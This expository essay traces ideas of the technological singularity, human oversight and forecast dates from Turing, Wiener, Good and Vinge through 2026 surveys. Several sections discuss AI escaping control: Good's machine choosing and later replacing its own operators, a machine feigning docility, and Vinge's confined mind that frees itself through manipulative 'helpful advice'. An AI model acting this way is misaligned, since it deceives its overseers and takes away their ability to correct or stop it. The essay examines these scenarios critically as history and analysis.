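# The technological singularity: its definitions, the limits of human oversight, and the published estimates of its date

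## What "singularity" means, and what a date for it refers to

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence drives change beyond what people can predict or control. People design machines, so a machine that surpassed people at design could build a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the event the "singularity" in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in 2005, giving 2045 as the date. The three men did not mean quite the same thing, and later writers have added other meanings. A prediction such as "the singularity will come in 2045" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which definition it uses.

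The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, often because it goes to infinity. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. *What is the Singularity?*, an essay from the futurist think tank Transpolitica, quotes an older use by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. His "singular points" are places, such as a watershed between two valleys, where an imperceptible nudge decides which way things fall, making prediction impossible.

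Vinge uses "singularity" in a sense close to Maxwell's, to mean a limit on prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point where "our models must be discarded", and in a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he called things beyond it "completely unknowable". Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about a mechanism, runaway self-improvement, which could happen whether or not anyone can predict what follows. A third sense comes from fitting curves to economic or population growth. The fitted formula sometimes reaches infinity at a finite date, and that date is called a singularity. Hardly anyone believes that the quantity would really become infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, treats the infinity as an idealisation, a sign that growth will change abruptly and that the formula will stop applying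 before that date.

Kurzweil defines the singularity by its pace, as change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes this definition alongside fifteen others. Other writers emphasize loss of control. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, and Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". The popular version now combines loss of control with loss of understanding. In *What Is Technological Singularity?*, an explainer for the trade site Built In, Becher describes people as no longer able to "understand or control" the machines.

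An event can be a singularity in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a country could lose control of its machines while its economy grew at only two percent a year.

### Predicting, understanding, monitoring, intervening

The phrase "beyond prediction or control" covers several human abilities, any of which can fail without the others. Prediction means saying in advance what a system will do. Understanding means explaining why it does it. Monitoring means observing its behaviour, and its reasoning where possible, well enough to notice trouble. Intervention means stopping or correcting it in time.

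Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrated Vinge's claim about prediction with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. That is correct, but the people in the room lose very little by being unable to predict its moves. They can see each move on the board, and the operator can print out the lines the program considered or unplug the machine. A spectator who can't predict the next move can still bet sensibly on who will win.

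In other set-ups, people lose a different ability. If the engine plays ten thousand games a second on a remote server and stores none of them, its programmers still understand the algorithm and can shut the server down, but nobody is monitoring the games. If the match takes place in a locked hall with a live broadcast, the audience can see every move but cannot intervene. Many modern engines score positions with a trained neural network. Their programmers can watch the games, switch the engine off and forecast the result, but often cannot explain why the network scores a particular sacrifice highly.

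Intervention can also fail when nothing blocks people from switching the machines off. One passage that Danaylov collects is by Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematician who became the Unabomber. He imagined people handing over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide, even though the off switch still worked.

Chess is an easy case, though, and a limited guide to harder ones, because the board has sixty-four squares and the worst outcome is a lost game. Outside such a setting, the abilities support each other. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as a problem in its own right, and one that makes it harder to understand a system's impact, verify its software and control it. Monitoring also requires the ability to judge what one sees. A beginner watching Deep Blue sees each move but can't tell whether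 it was a blunder. Someone supervising a machine that writes software or runs a laboratory may be in the same position, with more at stake.

The best-known definitions of the singularity concern prediction or control. "The point beyond which people cannot monitor machines" is a narrower definition than either. None of Sandberg's nine meanings or the sixteen definitions Danaylov quotes, which go back to 1847, takes this form. The closest is Sean Arnott's, which places the singularity at the moment when our creations understand us better than we understand them, but that is about understanding rather than monitoring. A published date for the singularity is therefore almost never a date for the end of monitoring. Monitoring could fail early, if nobody keeps the records of a system of modest ability, or last well into an intelligence explosion, if the explosion is slow and the instruments are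 good.

### The milestones that carry the dates

Most of the dates in circulation are for something the forecaster expects to come before the singularity, not for the singularity in any sense of the word.

The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The exact test varies widely. OpenAI's charter sets it at most economically valuable work, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has set it at pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and draws on the test batteries psychologists use on people. On its scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that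 human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better measure.

These differences can change the answer to whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that it has, because current systems beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held under definitions that count task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometrics or how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One author both chose the corpus and scored it, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts deserve little weight and may already be out of date. The more secure conclusion is that the same test results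 can support both "it is here" and "it is decades off".

Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a much lower bar, machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report written mostly by language models under human review, attaches the older definition to the 2024 survey's results.

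Superintelligence is a more distant milestone, which Bostrom defined in 1997 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving the systems that succeed them, with each gain making the next easier to reach. It concerns a single occupation, AI research and development, and Sarma and colleagues set the threshold at automating all or nearly all of that work. AI systems already help with parts of it, such as writing code and designing experiments.

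The order of these events is not fixed, and neither is the time between them. Machines might automate AI research while still failing at law or nursing, in which case recursive self-improvement would arrive before AGI. AGI might lead to superintelligence within months if each improvement makes the next one easier, or take decades if each makes the next one harder. Vinge expected the human era to end "shortly after" the creation of superhuman intelligence, but a reader can accept his date for superhuman intelligence without accepting that the human era would end soon afterwards.

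A single milestone can also have several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when its effects show up in productivity or employment. In American manufacturing, gains from electrification trailed adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They note that a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

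### How to read a forecast

A forecast consists of an event, its probability, the condition that probability depends on, and the date the forecast was made. Headlines usually give only the predicted year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, on condition that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that it would. The short version, that experts expect AGI by 2050, omits this condition. The date refers to when more than half of the institute's own panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system could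 transform many industries without passing this demanding test. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so these answers imply worse than even odds by 2050. The unconditional probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional probability at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. A straight line between those two points passes 62.5 percent in about 2057, so dropping the condition moved the date by about seven years. This estimate is rough because the institute took the two medians separately, and the product of two medians is not necessarily the median of the products.

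The autumn 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues illustrates the other parts. Its combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, so a writer could accurately quote either year. Respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider only whether HLMI is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. The date of the forecast matters too, because the same team's 2022 survey had put the 50 percent date at 2060, thirteen years later than the 2023 survey did.

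The wording of a question can also shift a forecast in ways that none of the four parts explains. In the same 2023 survey, the 50 percent date for machines being able to perform every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but a smaller group of respondents, asked about every *occupation*, gave 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. Respondents may have become more cautious after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, or they may have read "automated" as "actually replaced", although they were instructed not to. A 69-year gap between two forecasts therefore does not prove that the forecasters had different futures in mind.

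Conversely, people can expect the same future and give different dates because they define the singularity differently. In an invented example, Ines and Tom agree that in 2032 AI systems will take over all the research that produces the next AI systems, that a superintelligence will exist by 2040, and that in 2052 the machines will begin to change the economy faster than any firm or government can follow. Ines dates the singularity to 2032 because she means the moment when self-improvement starts to run by itself, while Tom dates it to 2052 because he means change too fast for people to keep up with. No experiment could settle this twenty-year difference, because they disagree only about the definition. Their friend Ruth expects the same events but gives no date, because she means loss of control, and all three expect that people will still be able to switch the machines off.

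Asking two forecasters to date each other's events can show whether they really disagree. If Tom also says 2032 for the takeover of AI research, he and Ines agree. If he says 2050, they disagree about how hard that research is to automate. Many disputes are real. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing even when they have fixed the definitions.

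## 1951 to 1965: the first accounts of machines beyond human supervision

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, discussed machines that would learn from experience in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Maurice Wilkes, who ran the computer at Cambridge, told listeners that year that they could count the working machines on the fingers of one hand. Turing said that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

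In another talk, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He didn't explain how anyone would recognise those moments. He seems to have thought that turning off the power might work, and that the harm would then be mostly to human pride.

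The same broadcast addressed a common reason for not worrying. Ada Lovelace, writing in the nineteenth century about Charles Babbage's planned computer, had said that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares how three of the speakers responded to this claim. Douglas Hartree accepted it. Max Newman had doubts, because a program of moderate length can produce calculations whose course even its author cannot predict. Turing rejected it. He agreed that a machine does only what we order, but said that we do not necessarily know what the consequences of our orders will be.

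Turing and Newman were right that people can't always predict what a machine will do, as any programmer who has hunted for a bug can confirm. But people can still watch and stop a machine they can't predict, as with Deep Blue. Turing offered little argument that machines would take over, and no date for it. The date he gave, the end of the century, was for a machine whose typed answers an examiner could hardly tell from a person's.

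### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first modern computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalls a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

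That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it is Ulam's paraphrase. He gives no date for the conversation and doesn't say which of the two men chose the word. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste, though he still had time to change it. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood, rather than simply growing towards infinity. If the two mathematicians meant the term strictly, it was a good image for the failure of prediction, but they may equally have meant "essential" in the everyday sense.

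Ulam's sentence about the singularity does not mention machines. It comes just after von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science. Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, later judged that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". Ulam's text supports that reading, but von Neumann had come close to Vinge's idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that automata (self-operating machines) have a critical level of complexity. A machine below that level can build only machines simpler than itself, while each machine above it can build a more complex one, and the process can become "explosive". However, he was describing complexity, not intelligence, and neither the lectures nor Ulam's memoir shows him connecting these machines to the singularity.

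Von Neumann's reputation shouldn't add much weight to the remark either. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of why historical events happen was too exclusively rational.

### Wiener: control can fail through speed alone

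Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, addressed the problem of when to turn off a machine. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues that people can lose control of a machine no cleverer than they are.

Wiener argues that people may take longer to understand a machine's behaviour than the machine takes to finish its task, although he concedes that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build. Machines already worked much faster than people over a limited range of operations, so criticism of what a machine is doing can arrive too late to be useful.

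Wiener then argues that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because a person also needs the information to know when to stop it. When a machine handles incoming data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compares the lack of this information to ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but patients can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position.

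A supervisor must notice the trouble, work out what it means and act before the harm becomes irreversible. For example, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres before the brakes engage. If a wall is 40 metres away, better brakes would not prevent the crash.

A real case came half a century later, on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of 2013. While looking for the fault, its staff made the problem worse by removing correct code from the servers that were working properly. The software was not intelligent and the staff could have shut it down, but they misunderstood what it was doing.

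One of Wiener's examples supports the argument less well than some of his others. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Someone could easily have checked the warehouse in that time. The factory fails because nobody is monitoring it, which is much easier to fix than a machine that people cannot supervise.

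Wiener also relies on a checkers program developed at IBM. After each batch of games, the program recalculated how much weight to give factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concludes that such programs "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control. This is too strong, since the programmer could restore the old weights whenever he liked. But he could no longer foresee the machine's tactics or follow the steps behind them.

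Engineers can get around the speed problem by slowing a machine down, making its actions reversible, or fitting an automatic cut-out that works as fast as the machine does. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough. But a cut-out responds only to the kinds of trouble its designers anticipated, so Wiener's conclusion still applies. If people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they must be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He gives the example of a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games because there are too few real nuclear wars to learn from. If the games' scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

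Wiener gave no date for any of this, and his argument didn't depend on one. He thought that for a long time there would be some level of thinking at which the human brain outperformed machines.

### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Six months after Wiener's article, *Science* published a paper with a very precise date and no thinking machines in it. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, called it *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960). They had collected about two dozen estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and fitted a curve to them:

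N = (1.79 × 10¹¹) / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The choice of a Friday the thirteenth was partly a joke, because the date could be off by five and a half years either way.

In ordinary exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays the same as the population grows. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that people cooperate against nature, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive and the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before. Starting from 1960, the formula gives successive doubling times of 34, 17 and 8 years. The curve is a hyperbola, with infinitely many doublings before the final date.

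The table compares the formula with the United Nations' later estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For about thirty-five years, the world's population was larger than the doomsday curve predicted. In 1980, for example, the formula's figure was slightly too low. The curve overtook the real population only in the mid-1990s, and the gap then widened very quickly.

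The curve required the population growth rate to rise from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.1 percent in 1980, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8 percent in 1980 and 1 percent in 2020. So the supposed feedback had stopped working some twenty years before the population totals showed it. Growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because the world ran out of food or space. The average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than two and a half by 2020, as contraception spread and more girls stayed in school. Larger and richer societies did keep more people alive, as von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed, but they also had fewer babies.

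In the autumn of 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, whereas the formula gave 179 billion for a year before its final date of 13 November. Population figures had shown decades earlier that the formula had failed. A formula that reaches infinity on a certain day has to fail before that day, so the date only sets a limit on how long the formula could hold. It had fitted two thousand years of population well, but that fit could not be used to predict when it would fail. Other hyperbolas may last longer, but anyone who extrapolates one needs a reason beyond the quality of the fit to think the feedback will continue.

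### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a feedback that runs through machines instead of births. He had the idea by 1959, when, as Muehlhauser records, he wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With one implicit step filled in (the first half of line 4), it goes like this:

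1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

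Lines 1 to 3 are sound. People designed the first machine, so if it is the best they can do, a designer that far surpasses them should be able to improve on it. The first problem is in line 4, which Good calls unquestionable.

Suppose the first machine has a design ability of 100 and each machine builds one successor. If the gains are 50, then 25, then 12.5, halving every time, ability never passes 200. If instead each machine is 50 percent better than its designer, ability passes 1,000 with the sixth successor. Lines 1 to 3 are true in both cases, but only the second resembles an explosion, and it would take sixty years to pass 1,000 if each generation took ten. Good can't get from "can design better machines" to "explosion" without claims about how fast the gains shrink, if they do, and how long each generation takes, and his argument includes neither claim.

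A new design also has to be built, and a chip factory takes years to construct, no matter who produced the design. Engineers have used computers to help design computers since the 1960s, and the result was steady improvement over decades. This is weaker evidence against Good's argument than it seems, because people still did much of the work and could slow down the rest. A machine that surpassed people at everything might also find ways to build factories faster, or improve its successor's software without a new factory. Good's inference could well be right, but it is a guess about the difficulty of engineering problems that nobody has yet reached, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

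Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion that begins with human-level AI and leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Good therefore needed to explain how engineers could get from a human-level machine to his starting point. He did so in reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when there is an easier way to make human brains. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, a figure he did not calculate.

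Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, so his phrase means any probability above 50 percent, and a forecaster who says 60 percent should expect to be wrong four times in ten. The missed date is weak evidence about his argument, which doesn't depend on it. The sentence containing the estimate, which organism.earth reproduces in a collection of his sayings, repeats the claim about the last invention but omits the condition that the machine be docile.

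Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that his theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. But ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People would then depend on the first machine's advice about how to control its successors, and they couldn't check that advice independently because they would be asking for help with a problem they couldn't solve themselves. Good's proviso that the machine be docile therefore matters a great deal for oversight. A docile machine's advice may be excellent, but following the advice of a machine that is only pretending to be docile could be worse than having none.

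By 1970 Good had written about Turing's off switch. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he warned that the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well. It could choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Unlike Wiener's operators, who do not know when to turn the machine off, Good's have come to prefer leaving it on. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

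Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

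## 1983 to 1993: Vinge's singularity and the dates he gave

Vernor Vinge first encountered the singularity as a problem in writing fiction. As a young writer, he tried to sell a story about a superhumanly intelligent person to John W. Campbell, the editor of the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. Campbell replied, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't give a character better ideas than he can think of himself.

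In 1982, while on a scientific panel, Vinge realised that real forecasts had the same problem. Soon after machines matched people, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes this recollection from a 2001 interview, along with part of his January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine. In the column he predicted, giving no date more specific than "soon", that people would create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

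The black hole is a good analogy for a theory failing, because the equations of general relativity break down at its centre, but it is misleading about what people outside can know. Nothing that falls into a black hole can send back a signal, whereas people might live alongside superhuman machines and keep watching them. Astronomers can also predict a lot about a black hole, such as how nearby stars will orbit it, without knowing what happens at the centre.

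Vinge built his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) around the idea. Its characters have skipped millions of years inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stops, and come out to find the rest of humanity has vanished. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand describes the evidence they piece together. Innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days, and then the record stops. Vinge never shows the event, which avoids Campbell's objection. Kirkus Reviews places the disappearance in the 23rd century, after various wars, so Vinge more or less followed the rule in his own column.

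In an afterword, however, Vinge predicted that the singularity would really happen within his readers' lifetimes, according to Brand. The novelist Jo Walton, writing for the science-fiction site Reactor (2008), recalled being astonished that he claimed to believe it. She compared him to someone in 1950 who notices that top speeds have gone from twenty miles an hour to supersonic in a century and therefore expects faster-than-light travel by 1983. Her comparison is a fair warning about trend lines, but Vinge had a reason to expect acceleration that her forecaster lacks, because a superhuman intelligence, unlike an aeroplane, might design a better version of itself.

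### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge gave his fullest account in March 1993, in a paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center ran with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users.
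- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But he also said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in notes he added in 2003 he said that the fourth does too, indirectly (Vinge 2013, in *Technological Singularity*). If hardware stalled, all four might fail together. If each route had a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 76 percent if they were independent, but with this shared dependence it could be little more than 30 percent.

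He called the third route intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely much easier than building a mind from nothing, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments to see what they could do together. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he also suggested that amplification could help with oversight, because researchers who improved their own abilities might be able to keep up as the runaway approached, and so keep some control over it. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, whereas a machine designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Vinge accepted this danger and hoped to reduce it by encouraging public research and spreading the benefits widely.

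Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity, whichever route came first. Without it, he expected people to get a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed. He reasoned that animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test each change on living creatures, while people can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals.

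This comparison makes faster progress plausible but doesn't show how much faster it would be. In a 1998 email debate on Vinge's ideas (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without speeding up progress much. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be doing too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that we can't use the historical record to predict how fast progress will be once computers do most of the thinking.

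### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished between weakly superhuman minds, which are like human minds but faster, and strongly superhuman minds, which are better in some way that extra speed could not supply. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

For example, a person whose brain ran a thousand times faster could do a year's legal research in about nine hours. The result would look like the work of a good lawyer, but another lawyer might need a year to follow it, so people overseeing the fast lawyer would have Wiener's problem, that criticism arrives too late. A strongly superhuman lawyer might rely on ideas that no human lawyer could ever grasp, so the people overseeing it might have no useful criticism to offer even if it waited for them.

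Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He described its communication most fully. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind, but that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

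Vinge's dog example illustrates the distinction well, but it is weak evidence that strong superhumanity is possible. Dogs lack language, and people have used language, writing and mathematics to understand many things that no one could hold in mind at once. The example does not show whether there is a further step as large as the one from dogs to people, or whether a patient human with enough paper can eventually follow any argument.

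### The prisoner and the rules

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could keep superhuman machines confined, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", and argued against physical confinement by asking readers to put themselves in the machine's place:

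1. You are locked in your house, with only limited data access to your masters outside.
2. Your masters think a million times more slowly than you do.
3. Over a period of years, as you experience them, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.
4. So a superhuman machine could escape from physical confinement too.

At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner, and while they sleep for eight hours, the prisoner has more than nine hundred years to think. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would feel like more than fifty thousand years to it.

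The first two lines set up the analogy. Line 3 is the important one, and Vinge supports it only by saying there is "little doubt" about it. Extra time to think doesn't give the prisoner more information. If a master takes a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits nearly two years for the reply, so it must plan its escape while knowing little about the world outside. Some prisons also have no way out that thought alone could find, just as a chess grandmaster can't escape a forced checkmate by thinking for longer.

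Line 3 is plausible because of the word "advice". People would build the machine for its ideas, and every idea they act on lets the machine affect the outside world. If they ignored everything it produced, it would be safe but useless. They could accept only advice they can check, such as a mathematical proof, which is often far easier to verify than to find. But they would then have to give up advice on subjects where checking is hard, like politics or medicine. Vinge's argument is therefore better as a warning about what people would lose by confining the machine than as a demonstration that confinement can't work.

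Line 4 depends on the machine wanting to leave. Readers assume this without noticing, because a person locked in a house wants to get out. A machine might not care where it was, although confinement might hinder almost any ambitious project it had. If line 4 holds for a weakly superhuman machine, a strongly superhuman one should find escape even easier. Vinge offered no proof from the theory of computation, but later writers have tried to replace his analogy with one.

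Vinge argued against building rules into the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He reasoned that rules strict enough to be safe would also forbid some useful actions. A machine that obeyed them would be clearly inferior to one without them, so human competitors would favour the more dangerous version.

This argument holds only when the benefits go to the person who chooses the machine and the harms go to someone else. Airlines don't remove safety systems to save money, because an airline whose planes crash loses its planes and passengers. A trading program that makes its owner rich while destabilising the market is a better example of what Vinge feared. If a machine escaped everyone's control, its buyer would suffer along with everyone else, but the buyer might not have believed the warning, or might have thought a rival would take the same risk anyway.

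### Why he thought a ban would fail

Vinge thought competition would also defeat any ban on the research. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it".

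That last claim is the weak point. Suppose two countries are racing to build a new weapon, and each does better by building it whatever the other does. Both will build it, even if both would prefer a world without it. But a government that feared a superhuman machine would expect both sides to lose control, so it would see no advantage in building one first. Each government would have reason to hold back, as long as it could trust or verify that the other was doing the same.

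Past bans have had mixed results. After governments agreed to outlaw biological weapons in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, as Vinge would have expected, but most countries never built such weapons. Whether a ban works depends largely on how easily violators can hide, and a laboratory that needs a few ordinary computers is easier to hide than one that needs its own power station. Vinge did not discuss this, and he concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" with much more certainty than his argument supports.

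But Vinge wrote that people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions, since even a large avalanche starts with something small. In the 2003 notes he added that planning might help only if the change was slow enough. He distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours (300 hours is less than two weeks), from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. The worst case he described was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two countries, in which people surrendered all control and judgment to destructive goals.

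### "Before 2005 or after 2030"

In the abstract of the 1993 paper, Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates as well, so that nobody could count his thirty years from a later start: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

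Vinge made two different forecasts. The thirty years in the first, counted from the symposium, ended in March 2023. It is almost impossible to test whether people had the "means to create" superhuman intelligence by then, but elsewhere in the paper he said that it would actually be created in that time, and it was not. The later limit in the second forecast, 2030, is four years away. Vinge never said how unlikely an outcome had to be to surprise him, so even if the second forecast fails, that will not show exactly how wrong he was.

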